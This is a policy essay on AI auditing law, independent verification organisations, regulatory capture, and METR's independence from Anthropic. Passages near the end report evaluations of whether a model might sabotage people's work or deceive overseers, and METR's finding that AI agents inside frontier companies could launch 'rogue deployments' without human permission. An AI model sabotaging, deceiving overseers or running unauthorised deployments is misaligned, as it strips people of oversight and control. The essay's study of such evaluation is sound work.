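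Answering a subpoena also takes money and staff time that a small non-profit may not have. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to get insurance. An institute can prepare by publishing its donors, buying legal insurance before it criticises a large company, and setting a policy on which records it keeps. It has to set the records policy early, because once a lawsuit is likely it may no longer be allowed to delete relevant records.

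## Taking on an official role as auditor or verifier

An institute that has advised on an AI law may later want to help enforce it. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that give private organisations a formal role in checking AI companies or their products. An institution that accepts such a role gains standing that a private contract can't provide. It also takes on legal duties, and an official can remove it from the role.

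### What an official role changes

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) with proven skill in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The law also states that California does not endorse any system an IVO has assessed (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

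An official role doesn't always bring a right to information. Illinois pairs its compulsory audits with rules on access, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* (2026), but an IVO in California will see only what its client agrees to show. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing, the IVO list the evidence it needs. The body that designated the IVO would check that the request was proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision if the company objected. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

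The duties are heavier under a companion law, AB 1405. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. They must keep records for ten years, tell the client what they could not assess, and let their staff report misconduct to the state. A person can't audit work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months, or seek a job there during the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

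An evaluator will probably have to register if it checks whether a developer's safeguards satisfy SB 53, but probably not if it only measures a model's hacking ability. The fee could matter to a small non-profit, because the state may set it high enough to cover the cost of running the register. In 2025 officials estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year.

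Neither California law requires anyone to publish an audit's findings. The auditor's report goes to the client, and an IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding. An evaluator with an official role would therefore have to negotiate the right to publish its findings.

An auditor also risks lawsuits from people who relied on its work. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have protected IVOs from being sued except for wilful misconduct. That would have helped non-profits that can't afford much insurance, but it would have left the victims of a careless audit without a claim against the auditor.

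### Six schemes

By December 2026 none of these schemes had yet obliged a company to undergo an audit.

| Scheme | Who designates the verifier | Is it compulsory? | What the verifier checks | Who chooses and pays | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Government Operations Agency | No | Risks from an AI system or model | The client may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
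| California AB 1405 (law) | Auditors register with the same agency | Registration is; the law does not itself require audits | Controls needed to comply with state law | The client may pay a reasonable fee | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | No designating body | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | The developer hires an auditor, who must be financially independent of it | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
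| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five IVOs | No | Whether models meet standards for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms | Developers may apply to an approved IVO; the law sets no payment rule | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months for the largest developers | Whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks | The assessor must be a licensed IVO | Not yet law |
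| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nobody | No | Companies' safeguards and internal controls | Companies engage the auditor; payment unsettled | Signed September 2026 |

Illinois comes closest to a public audit requirement. Developers must retain an independent third-party auditor each year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, according to FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Most of the law's duties start in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). But because the developer writes the framework it is audited against, an auditor might have to pass a company that follows a weak one.

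Connecticut gives verifiers even more discretion. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and measures of success. The department can reject a poor proposal, but if it approves several, a developer can look for the least demanding one. The department's evaluation of the pilot is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts, so legislators may have to judge the idea on very few cases.

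The White House Accord did not create a licence for auditors, so an institution that audits a company under the accord has only the legal authority its contract gives it.

### The case for private governance under public licence

These laws draw on an idea that *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) sets out in detail. Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A frontier developer that chose to join one would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, it would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

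Ball doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough. He estimates that an AI capability that is expensive today becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so by the time a regulator had spent two years writing a rule, the danger could have spread far beyond the companies the rule was meant for. Private bodies could revise their requirements sooner and hire specialists whom governments struggle to attract. Since nobody knows which methods work best, he wants these bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between developers, which might carry less antitrust risk than developers sharing it directly.

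He would apply the rules to the company instead of to a particular model, because developers change their models almost weekly. This would let a verifier look at research practices and internal use as well as the finished product. It would also make the verifier's job much larger.

When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an American organisation that promotes IVOs. Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's first version resembled Ball's scheme. The attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). They also dropped a weak safeguard, described in the California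 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, that would have had applicants audit their own independence from industry.

Without the presumption, companies have less reason to hire an IVO. They may still hire one to reassure customers or insurers, or to have evidence to show a court. Fathom's own survey found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but most of them probably knew little about IVOs beforehand. Public approval also doesn't show that companies will volunteer.

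### How competition can reward leniency

Competition among auditors creates a problem because the company being checked is usually also the customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Of the securities given that rating that year, 83 per cent were later downgraded.

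Official recognition made credit rating agencies more powerful without making them more careful. US financial rules relied on ratings from recognised agencies, so a good rating was valuable to a bank even if investors doubted it. An AI certificate that protected a developer in court could be valuable in a similar way, even if the audit behind it was poor. SB 813's final text reduces that danger because a judge can ask how good the audit was.

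The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies' ratings of companies rose and became worse at predicting which ones would default. The study can't rule out every other cause, but its findings are a serious problem for anyone who expects competition between verifiers to improve their work. Competition probably helps much more with speed and price, which the client can see, than with strictness, which the client may not want.

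Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a different conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts put both fees at risk. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's transactions, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

AB 1405 deals with part of this problem by barring an auditor from evaluating a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. But a consulting firm could still build safeguards for one developer and audit another, and it might be reluctant to criticise a method it sells.

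### What each safeguard can do

Rotating auditors limits the harm from a long relationship between auditor and client. An auditor that expects to leave in three years has less to gain from keeping the client happy, and its successor may find what it missed. After Enron's collapse, Congress made audit firms change the partner in charge of each public company's audit every five years. But a company that chooses its next auditor can choose a lenient one, and every auditor still wants a reputation that attracts other clients.

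Random assignment answers that part of the objection because the company can't choose the verifier most likely to approve it. Connecticut's maximum of five independent verification organisations (IVOs) may be too few for random assignment to work, particularly if each specialises in a different harm.

Neither method detects careless auditing. To detect it, someone has to repeat part of the auditor's work, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial. Congress applied the same principle to accounting in 2002 by creating a board that inspects audit firms.

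An IVO that could lose its licence has a reason to worry about gross failure even when its client is satisfied. Under Connecticut's unusually direct rule, the state can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material flaw in the IVO's methods. The rule should work tolerably well for frequent, limited harms, but the penalty would come too late for a catastrophe.

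Officials may also hesitate to remove one of very few verifiers. Andersen stopped auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, which left large companies with only four major audit firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. An AI regulator with only two competent verifiers for biological risks would have even more reason to forgive a bad audit. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to impose.

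The California and Connecticut laws rely mainly on conflict-of-interest rules and loss of official status. They don't require rotation, random assignment or repeat tests, so a company keeps most of its power to choose a lenient verifier. California's agency could still add these safeguards to its criteria.

Even all four together wouldn't fix a bad standard. Rating agencies used models that badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. An honest agency using the same models would have reached much the same ratings.

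### Frontier models or systems in everyday use

Kalkar and colleagues criticize IVO schemes for mostly serving frontier companies and focusing on catastrophic risk. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

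They argue that the need for an IVO depends on how people use a model. The same model might draft emails, which needs no outside check, and screen job applicants, which may well need one. An employer can't use a developer's certificate for resisting biological misuse to judge whether the hiring tool is fair. An IVO should therefore limit its finding to a particular version and use, and reassess it when either changes.

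Organisations that use AI lack the information to check it themselves. When Michigan's auditor general examined the state's automated unemployment system, the agency depended on an outside developer for data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues want laws to require developers to share the information that independent verification organisations (IVOs) need to assess systems in use. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so a wider role for IVOs could bring their employers business, but the Michigan case shows that the lack of information is a real problem.

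Ball had already given reasons to put severe risks first. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in frontier models, so testing those models gives governments a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do. Only a few companies build them, so governments can oversee them without a huge new agency. Other developers may copy these companies' safety practices. Ball would let legislators add harms such as algorithmic bias later, with matching legal protection for companies that take part.

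His argument is strongest for compulsory audits, since there are few evaluators and a catastrophic failure may be impossible to undo. It is not a reason to exclude everyday systems from voluntary schemes. A hiring audit needs experts in employment and discrimination, who are mostly not the people who test models for help with weapons. SB 813 already covers AI systems as well as models, and Connecticut's pilot includes privacy harms. Kalkar and colleagues' criticism applies more directly to Illinois and the federal bill.

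### Certifying a company and advising on its law

Auditors have a stake in laws about auditing. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, reports that its founder, Shea Brown, testified for AB 1405 while the bill was before the Assembly. His experience was useful to legislators, but rules that exclude careless competitors could also benefit his firm. A policy institute that becomes an IVO would likewise have both useful knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

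Suppose an institute audits a large developer under the Illinois law, and a legislator then proposes requiring audits every two years instead of every year. Opposing the change would protect the institute's own income, while supporting it could look like a favour to its client. The institute's argument could be right in either case, but officials would have good reason to discount it.

The institute's policy work could also damage the credibility of its audits. If it campaigns for stricter rules on a developer and later fails that developer in an audit, the company can say the institute had decided the result in advance. When California's agency sets the rules for suspending and removing IVOs, it must consider conduct that casts reasonable doubt on their objectivity. SB 813 doesn't ban advocacy, but a public campaign against a current client would be obvious grounds for a complaint.

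Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from deciding which risks need regulation. That is a sensible limit on the certifying role, but it shouldn't stop auditors from sharing what they learn. An IVO may be the first to learn that a legal definition is unworkable or that companies keep failing in the same way. It can report this to legislators, combining results from several clients to avoid exposing any one of them. It can also disclose that it earns money from audits.

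Auditors also need to limit the advice they give clients. AB 1405 calls for auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix a deficiency, but they can't later audit a control they materially designed. An auditor can therefore tell a developer that its monitoring must catch a certain kind of attack, and leave the developer to build the monitor.

**A policy institute can certify a company and give technical evidence about the law, but it shouldn't campaign over that company's obligations at the same time.** To do both, it should put the audit work in a separate organisation with its own board, staff and money. An internal barrier between the two teams would be cheaper, but it offers less protection when the same director is responsible for both budgets. An institute with a dozen staff will usually have to choose between auditing and campaigning, and if its main strength is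 arguing for better rules, it should leave certification to others.

California's agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria, and it must consult AI auditors, companies and civil society groups where appropriate. An institute can take part in the consultation without applying to become an IVO. If it hopes to apply, it should say so in its first submission.

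## Checking whether an institution has been captured

When an auditor passes a developer's safeguards, the auditor may be lenient or the safeguards may be good. Outsiders can't tell which from the verdict alone, because an honest institution will often agree with the companies it works with too. Friendships between the two sides make capture easier but don't prove it, since many people judge their friends fairly.

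### What an accuser has to show

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic policy historian David Moss, collects studies of how special interests influence regulators. In his chapter, Carpenter asks three things of anyone who alleges capture. They should say what the public interest required and be ready to defend that view. They should show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards a special interest. They should also show that the special interest deliberately pursued this change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

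*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this standard to AI. It defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad policy that no company pushed for doesn't count, and neither does successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public.

The same standard can apply to an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator promises to test whether a model will help with weapons, hack or deceive its overseers, but shifts away from that aim by leaving deception out of its report. If emails show that the company offered more access in return for dropping the topic, the case for capture is strong. If the evaluator dropped it because its only specialist in deception resigned, the problem is staffing. If the company had asked for the omission and the evaluator had refused, that would be a failed attempt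 at capture.

Outsiders rarely see such emails, so they can seldom prove that an institution is captured. But a funder or board doesn't need proof to tighten the rules. For example, it can bar an analyst from assessing a company she hopes to join, without claiming that she has ever slanted a finding.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does the public some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. An evaluator that is too gentle may also be worth having, depending on how much its readers rely on it.

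### Two studies of companies' influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024 who worked on AI policy in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. Two researchers then separately classified the answers.

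Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials consider) in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in ten, information management in nine, and status and media capture in seven each. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which is the older and more familiar idea of capture. Most interviewees thought US policy on general-purpose AI was not captured at the time.

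The interviews record what informed people believed, and the sample was small and not random. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted them to mention items they would otherwise have forgotten. RAND conducted the study and paid for it with gifts from supporters. Critics had accused RAND of carrying a philanthropist's priorities into federal policy. That doesn't discredit the results, but the study couldn't test the critics' complaint because it looked only at corporate influence.

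In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and media reports to draw up 27 patterns of corporate capture. They then found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

The most common cases involved narrative capture, such as claims that regulation stifles innovation. The other large group involved companies breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or interpreting them in contentious ways. News articles record public arguments better than private meetings, so the ranking partly reflects what journalists could see. A company that says regulation stifles innovation is making an argument, and it may be right in a particular case. Under Carpenter's standard, someone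 would still have to show that the argument moved a policy away from the public interest.

Both studies are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed. According to both, much of this influence comes early, when people are still deciding what the problem is. That is also when many officials consult independent institutions.

### How the same channels reach an intermediary

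| Channel | Interviews | Acting on a regulator | Acting on an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company promotes its own safety policy as the model for a law | It gives access for some questions and not others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately | Company staff argue over a draft before critics have seen it |
| Academic capture | 10 | Officials rely on research that companies support | An institute hires and cites researchers whom companies have supported |
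| Information management | 9 | A company withholds facts about its models | It selects the logs and documents an evaluator reads |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives | Evaluators admire the company's researchers as leaders of their own field |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events influence what officials read | A company publicises the institute's favourable findings |

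Agenda-setting may be the hardest of these to notice, because every sentence in the resulting report can be true. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more figures than anyone else. Evaluators spend most of their time on technical details. An evaluator could measure how well a company monitors its AI agents, suggest several good fixes, and never ask whether the company should be running those agents at all.

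The same staffer pointed out that companies can support academics who already agree with them, as tobacco companies may have done. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of conference-goers, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share said they had.

Governments face more lopsided advocacy than evaluators do. In 2023, industry employed 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. An evaluator may deal with only a few company employees, but it does so daily and needs their help to finish its work.

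In Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak described a subtler influence, cultural capture, on financial regulators before the 2008 crisis. Regulators may adopt an industry's views without being offered anything, because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. A regulator who has dinner with bankers hears their side of an argument more often and finds it awkward to contradict them.

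No one told Wei and colleagues that officials identified with the AI industry in this way, but evaluators are more likely to. An evaluator and a company's safety researcher may have trained together and chosen their careers because they fear the same catastrophe. Both may see the company's sales department as the opponent. The evaluator could then trust the safety team too readily, including about what the company can't safely publish.

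Many interviewees thought cultural capture was largely impossible to fix with specific rules. Hiring people from different backgrounds and warning staff about the problem may help. An institute can also pay someone outside its social circle, such as an aviation inspector or a sceptical academic who has no wish to work in AI, to criticise a draft.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for licensed private regulators, acknowledges that these regulators might help their clients cheat on the government's goals. But a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and compare their reports. That advantage depends on the government having the money and experts to compare them.

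### What a clean report is worth

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much damage a captured evaluator can do. Suppose an evaluator receives 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious problem. It finds the problem in 70 per cent of those models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound ones.

It therefore reports a problem in 140 of the flawed models and 40 of the sound ones. The other 820 get a clean report, and 60 of those have a problem the evaluator missed. For a model with a clean report, the chance of a serious problem is:

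(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 7 per cent

Now suppose that half the adverse findings are published as clean reports instead. That adds 70 flawed models and 20 sound ones to the models with clean reports, for a total of 910, of which 130 are flawed. A model with a clean report then has a 14 per cent chance of a serious problem. The report still lowers the original risk, but by less than half as much as before.

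| Evaluator | Chance of a problem after a clean report | Chance after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7% | 78% |
| Suppresses half its adverse findings | 14% | 78% |
| Suppresses all of them | 20% | It publishes none |
| Suppresses nothing but finds only 35% of real problems | 15% | 64% |

An adverse report is equally strong evidence whether it comes from an honest evaluator or from one that suppresses a random half of its findings. So a reader who suspects an evaluator of being too close to a company should discount its clean reports but keep believing its adverse ones. Critics sometimes dismiss everything a suspect evaluator publishes, including its adverse reports.

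The last row of the table describes an evaluator that publishes every finding. If a company gives it too little time or keeps it away from the riskiest systems, its clean reports may be as weak as those of an evaluator that hides half of what it finds. A guaranteed right to publish doesn't fix this, so the evaluator needs to report what it could have detected as well as what it found.

Suppression may also mean that no report appears at all. In this example, if the public knows that an assessment began and no report follows, the chance of a serious problem is 78 per cent. Some companies will withdraw for harmless reasons. If one in ten of those heading for a clean report did so, the figure would fall to 44 per cent, still more than twice the original risk. The public can draw these inferences only if it knows that the assessment began. A public register that listed each assessment on the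 day it started would provide that information and cost very little.

A long run of clean reports is weaker evidence of capture than it seems. If results are independent of one another, the honest evaluator would produce ten clean reports in a row about 14 per cent of the time, and the one that suppresses half its findings would do so about 39 per cent of the time. Such a run should make a reader more suspicious, but not convinced, that the evaluator has been captured. Few AI evaluators have published enough comparable reports for the count alone to show much.

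### Signs an outsider can check

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The institution has published no adverse finding for years | It examined few systems, or they were sound | Another evaluator's results on the same systems |
| An assessment starts but no report appears | The company cancelled the product | A register that gives the reason |
| A topic disappears after a new partner or donor arrives | The specialist left, or another group covers it better | The work plans from before and after |
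| Staff leave for a company they assessed | Few other employers need their skills | When they applied, and whether they stopped work on that company at once |
| The company saw the draft | It was checking facts and trade secrets | A list of the changes it asked for and the ones it got |
| Redactions fall mainly on evidence for unwelcome conclusions | That evidence is the most useful to attackers or competitors | A second evaluator with access to both versions |
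| The institution criticises only companies it doesn't work with | Its partners may be more careful | A test of a partner's public model without the partner's help |
| Its staff never disagree in public with a partner or each other | A small team reached a real consensus | Predictions that staff wrote down before the test |

Most institutions will show one or two of these signs. Staff moves are nearly unavoidable in a field with so few employers, and letting a company check a draft for errors is ordinary good practice. The signs are more worrying when several of them favour the same company or donor. Anyone checking for capture should also look for signs of independence, such as an institute continuing to work on a topic after a large funder lost interest in it.

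The institution shouldn't fill in the checklist alone. Every two years, its board could appoint an outsider for a single review, give that person the unpublished drafts and correspondence, and promise in advance to publish the conclusions. The published version would have to omit some company secrets, so the reviewer would need to sign a confidentiality agreement. This is inconvenient, but without the drafts a reviewer could check only half the signs in the table.

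### METR's ties to Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside frontier companies. Within days, critics asked whether METR was independent enough.

*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, based part of its case on personal ties. It repeated claims from the New York Post that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. It also mentioned that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Coefficient Giving.

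Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, relied on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credited METR with candour but argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Other critics looked at funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a post by the writer Kevin Bass that drew almost five million views. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit.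 Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

If the chain existed, the incentive would be large. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. A bad report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent would then cost the holder up to $77 million. But the last link, funding for METR, is doubtful. The donor list on METR's website names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, though. It ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds but not the names of their contributors. METR could settle much of this by saying whether either organisation has ever supported it, directly or through a pooled fund.

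METR responds to such concerns by refusing money from AI companies and their staff, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. Under the policy, METR should write down any conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies that test to METR and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He maps the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and evaluators, and asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the bodies that inspect those companies.

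His map is good evidence that the field is small and that its members share funders and former employers. He says that it isn't exhaustive and that his argument is more about structure than anyone's conduct, so the map supports stricter precautions better than it supports a finding of capture. A weakness of the policy is that METR's own people imagine what the outsider would think, and they may be poor judges of how their friendships look to a stranger. METR could ask a few outsiders about real cases.

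METR has published findings that are unflattering to AI companies, which is some evidence that it has not been captured. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down.

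METR also lets readers follow its dealings with Anthropic. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and revised versions of an Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on non-public material, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where such material affected its conclusions.

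The largest test so far came on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have been pleased by the finding, so the report doesn't clearly count as adverse.

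METR's own expectations are stronger evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The researchers apparently changed their minds because of what they saw. Another METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, then wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, a remark that an institution anxious to please Anthropic would have discouraged.

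But readers can't check the conclusion themselves. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as writing, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

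That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of the people whose independence is in dispute. A second group with no social ties to either side could read the unredacted evidence and say only whether it supports METR's conclusion, which would reveal nothing to competitors.

Some other signs in METR's record are less reassuring. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The three without company involvement all examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. There is an innocent explanation, since early access to American models requires a partnership. But METR could also test an American company's model after release without the company's help, which would show whether its results change when the company isn't cooperating.

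METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected its Frontier Risk Report pilot. It let companies leave silently until they approved the use of their information, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An editor might cut such claims for good reasons, but if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, the report would lean towards the companies.

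By Carpenter's standard, the critics have not shown that METR is captured. METR has a clear public aim, and companies plainly won concessions on how it works, but the critics lack evidence that those concessions changed its main conclusions. The concessions and the personal ties are still good reasons to have another evaluator repeat some of METR's work.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic properly and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. These problems have little to do with capture, because even a fully independent evaluator would have them. Changing METR's social ties or donors wouldn't solve them.

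### Philanthropists, schools of thought and governments

Groups other than AI companies could also capture an institution. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry, and that any of them might try to influence a regulator. They could also fund a policy institute. For example, if an institute recommends that only licensed lawyers may check AI-written contracts, its donors deserve a careful look.

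A philanthropist who fears an AI catastrophe also has an interest, though usually not a financial one. The test for capture is the same, so someone would have to show that an institute moved away from its stated purpose, that the move suited the donor, and that the donor worked to bring it about. The reporting on RAND and the 2023 executive order did not establish all three.

Such a donor might prefer alarming findings, which would reverse the earlier calculation. Suppose the evaluator publishes all its adverse findings and presents one in ten of its clean results as a problem. The chance of a serious problem after a clean report is still 7 per cent, but the chance after an adverse report falls from 78 to 56 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which findings a funder prefers before deciding which reports to discount.

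Capture by a school of thought is harder to test for because a school of thought has no headquarters and its members may never ask the institution for anything. People who share its assumptions hire one another and find the same questions interesting. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raised this possibility about the United Nations' panel of 40 AI experts. The panel's first report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk far more attention than the harms of existing systems, much like the research of some of its most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel never explained how it had ranked its topics, so readers couldn't tell whether the ranking reflected considered judgement or the members' habits. They did not doubt the members' integrity.

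An institute can partly guard against this by publishing why it chose some topics and rejected others, and by publishing dissenting views. The UN panel noted only that "no member endorses every point", without saying who disagreed or about what. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR acknowledged some disagreement within its team over the November report, which is a small point in METR's favour.

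Governments have more direct means of control. They appoint the members of the UN's AI panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and the panel's reports have to fit a diplomatic timetable. Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They asked whether the AI panel's work would need similar approval, and found no answer.

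The panel also named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues said that missing disclosure is not evidence of capture. They asked for members' declarations of interests, a committee that can make members stand aside, and pooled money so that no government pays for a particular result. They also disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

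The telling sign of capture in an institute with a government contract is whether it has ever published something the ministry disliked. A ministry that wants to attract AI investment may prefer reassuring results, and one that wants a larger security budget may prefer frightening ones.

### When the accusation is itself a form of lobbying

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). He judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings, and called the accusation convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors and for officials who wanted faster development.

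Clark's sincerity matters less than he and Sacks suggest, because a company's motives don't determine whether the rules it supports harm the public. To establish capture, Sacks would need to name a rule that Anthropic obtained and show how it harmed the public. Opponents of regulation can do without this evidence, since suspicion alone may be enough to defeat a bill.

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who complain of capture, because the complaint often serves their own interests. They cite Adler (2021), which describes how the charge of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing business. The old rules may well have protected taxi owners, but the new companies stood to profit from deregulation.

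*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect people from AI risk regulatory capture, because officials who know little about the technology must learn about it from the dominant companies. That danger is real, but companies can also lobby for having no rule, and this is the outcome that worried most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed. Officials who depend on companies for expertise could fund other sources of it instead of giving up on the law.

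The same caution applies to attacks on evaluators. A developer that wants to avoid inspection benefits if the public decides that every inspector is corrupt. Bak-Coleman's and Gyges's criticisms could lead to better safeguards, but a company could also cite them as a reason to refuse all evaluators. Critics who want better safeguards should say what arrangement would satisfy them, such as a different funder, a second evaluator or a public inspectorate. If they would not accept any evaluator as independent enough, they are objecting to evaluation itself.
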